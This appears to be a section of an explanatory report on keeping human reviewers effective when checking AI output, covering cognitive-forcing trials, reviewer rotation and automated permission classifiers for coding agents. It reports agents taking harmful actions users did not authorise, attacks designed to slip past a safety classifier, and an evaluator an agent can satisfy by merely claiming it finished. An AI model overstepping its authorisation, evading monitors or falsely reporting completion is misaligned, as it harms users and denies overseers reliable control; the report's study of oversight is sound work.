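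The harm from showing verdicts with reasoning is better established than the benefit of showing evidence alone. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, and only showing evidence by itself produced a significant overall gain (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong would be nearly one in five.

The gain also disappeared as people got more practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all sentences, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard ones. The software may have saved experienced raters little effort because they could find good sources themselves. Showing them the AI's full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, now made them significantly less accurate than working alone.

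Practice may explain part of the study's most impressive result. Jain and colleagues combined the AI's verdicts on the easy sentences with the majority vote of people on the hard ones. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when those people had evidence and 89.3% when they worked without help. But the 89.3% figure comes from the first round, when the pool of raters had less experience. In the last round, people without help brought the combination to 90.3%.

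### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. Doctors used checklists and deliberate pauses this way before *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

Forcing changes the other side of the comparison. If accepting an output without checking it takes effort a, then a check is worthwhile when

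p × d × V > c − a

Suppose accepting a booking now takes 30 cents' worth of effort, for example because the clerk has to come up with a reason for approving it. If checking the booking already provides a reason, only a clerk who skips the check has to make this extra effort, and the threshold falls from 3.1% to 1.25%. But if clerks have to do the same extra work whether or not they check, the threshold stays at 3.1% and the job just takes longer.

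In Buçinca and colleagues' laboratory study, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or give their own answer first. The wait is relevant to effort-cost models because it removes the time a person would save by accepting the suggestion at once.

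| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also didn't improve their answers overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and the averages imply that the gain on those was almost cancelled by a loss of about five percentage points on the meals where it was right. On the harder test, which also required choosing the best substitute, people followed the AI's mistakes 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

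People found the forcing designs more complex. Across all designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An employer who lets reviewers choose their favourite interface may therefore get the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

### Asking for reasons and first answers

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tried a different kind of forcing in a university classroom. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with references that didn't exist. All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion, and about half also had to write a reason for each decision.

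Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones, while the others accepted 65% and 81%. A general reluctance to accept suggestions would have lowered both acceptance rates. If we treat each group's averages as one reviewer's results, d′ is about 1.3 for the students who wrote reasons and 0.5 for the others, which means that those who wrote reasons were much better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones.

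They also took much longer. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was nearly five minutes with written reasons and two minutes without. Some of the extra time went on typing, so the difference doesn't measure how much longer they spent thinking.

Many of the reasons were shallow. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding" and "it's reasonable," and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same pasted phrase. Ten of the 64 who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions. Requiring reasons may work for eight decisions in one class, but giving them could easily become a habit by the eight-hundredth, when reviewers have a stock phrase ready and the value of *a* falls almost to zero. The students also had plenty of flaws to find, since half of the suggestions were flawed.

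Students in the trial had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, which seems worth copying. Many approval systems ask for an explanation only when someone rejects an output. In the formula, asking only then adds effort after a check that finds an error, which gives reviewers another reason not to check.

Answering first did not help physicians judge heart sounds with a failing AI. Schlicker and colleagues had 24 randomly chosen physicians classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and then let them change their own. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the 24 physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With groups this small, that difference on its own could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the improvement the researchers had predicted.

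The effort of checking can't explain this failure, because these physicians had already listened to the recording and committed to an answer. Their first answers stayed about as accurate as before, but some physicians then switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Answering first also didn't make them more likely to notice that the AI had got worse.

The AI in this trial gave only a label, "normal" or "abnormal," so the physicians had no reasoning to examine. They could only decide whether to trust the label over their own judgment, and they had read that the AI was 96% accurate. The students could look for flaws in the content of a suggestion. This may be why asking for reasons worked better than asking for a first answer, but the trials differed in many other ways, and nobody has compared the two methods on the same task.

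### Breaks, rotation and separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers schedule compulsory breaks for reviewers, have them share long or high-stakes jobs in shifts, and rotate them between different tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. They base these recommendations on research in other fields and did not test them on people who oversee AI agents.

A break may restore attention lost during a shift, but a reviewer who has stopped looking because the AI seems reliable will come back with the same belief. The evidence from related tasks is mixed. Participants in a study by Vance and colleagues became more careful again after a day or more away from security warnings, but ten-second breaks didn't stop students' attention from declining in a study by Robison and colleagues.

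Rotating reviewers into unaided work could also maintain the skills they need to check effectively. It would show them how often they disagree with the AI when they work alone, which might correct a belief that the AI is never wrong. However, someone who has just switched tasks may need time to remember what a normal output looks like.

Mitchell and colleagues would also separate the person who approves an AI's output from anyone who benefits from its approval. A programmer who wants to finish a task has a reason to click "allow" that a colleague with no deadline lacks. Separation also removes a reason to avoid looking for errors if the reviewer no longer has to fix them.

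But an independent reviewer knows less about the work. The programmer may see immediately that a command deletes the wrong folder, while the colleague first has to find out what the folder is for. Separation can therefore raise both the stake and the effort cost, and without a trial we can't tell which effect is larger. Mitchell and colleagues also advise employers to drop targets for output volume, which would give even a reviewer within the team less reason to hurry.

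### Handing routine approvals to a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode goes further than a guard that sends fewer requests, because a classifier checks each action in the user's place. It allows most actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's project. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user about each action.

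This is in use, and the main evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product. In the tester study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did equally well early and late in a session. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7% of the attacks that the testing firm Apollo Research designed to get past it, down from 12%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

 

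Automated checkers did worse in *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), which tested those in three coding products on actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Claude Code's checker missed 67% of 24 such actions, Codex's missed 92% of 84 and Qwen Code's missed 80% of 35. Adding an explicit statement of what the user had allowed reduced the miss rates to 8%, 20–26% and 20%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The sets of actions were small, but the improvement suggests that the checkers had lacked information, like the people in Hossain and colleagues' study who saw only a short description.

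Automated checkers can also depend too much on the agent's own account. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a separate evaluator that decides whether the agent has reached a goal the user set. The evaluator judges only what appears in the conversation and doesn't run commands or read files. If the goal is for certain tests to pass, the conversation includes the results, but if the goal is to "finish the project," the agent can satisfy the evaluator by asserting that it has finished.

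The main objection to replacing approval prompts with a classifier is that commands it wrongly allows run without anyone looking, whereas a prompt gives a person a chance to stop them. After a long run of sessions without apparent trouble, the user has little reason to suspect the classifier, just as the travel clerk had little reason to suspect the AI after 23 bookings that seemed correct.

Having people review every command the classifier allows might not help much. In Anthropic's test, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six (5%) of those. They refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, so they were more likely to miss the commands that the classifier also missed. Adding the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Specialists with more time and more at stake might do better,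 and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Random audits of allowed actions can reveal misses, but rare misses take a long time to appear. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and the classifier wrongly allows one harmful action a day. Someone who carefully audits 100 random actions a day will find one of these misses about every 100 days. Planting dangerous commands tests the classifier much faster, but it has the same limit as planting errors for people. Anthropic's earlier post describes another safeguard, a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools so that a miss does less damage. The sandbox takes a lot of upkeep because users have to configure each new capability.

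A good automated checker may also leave people less able to take over when it fails. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation that decides how much to spend on maintaining its staff's checking skills. In their simulated example, the organisation with the weakest automated checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. The organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% while the checker works, but it no longer pays for routine practice and catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. After ten periods of rebuilding skills, the gap between the two organisations shrinks to about six percentage points. These figures follow from the values Gan and Gan chose, and the model assumes that the organisation notices the failure immediately.

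Gan and Gan also cite evidence from several centres that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill, but they may also have been making less effort or seeing different patients.

Some regulators already require people to keep practising. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter, and an airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests without the software, and supervision for anyone who has fallen below the minimum. In their model, guaranteeing that people could catch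 at least half of all errors during any failure adds about 15% to costs for the organisation with the best checker. It adds nothing for organisations with weaker checkers, because their staff already get enough practice.
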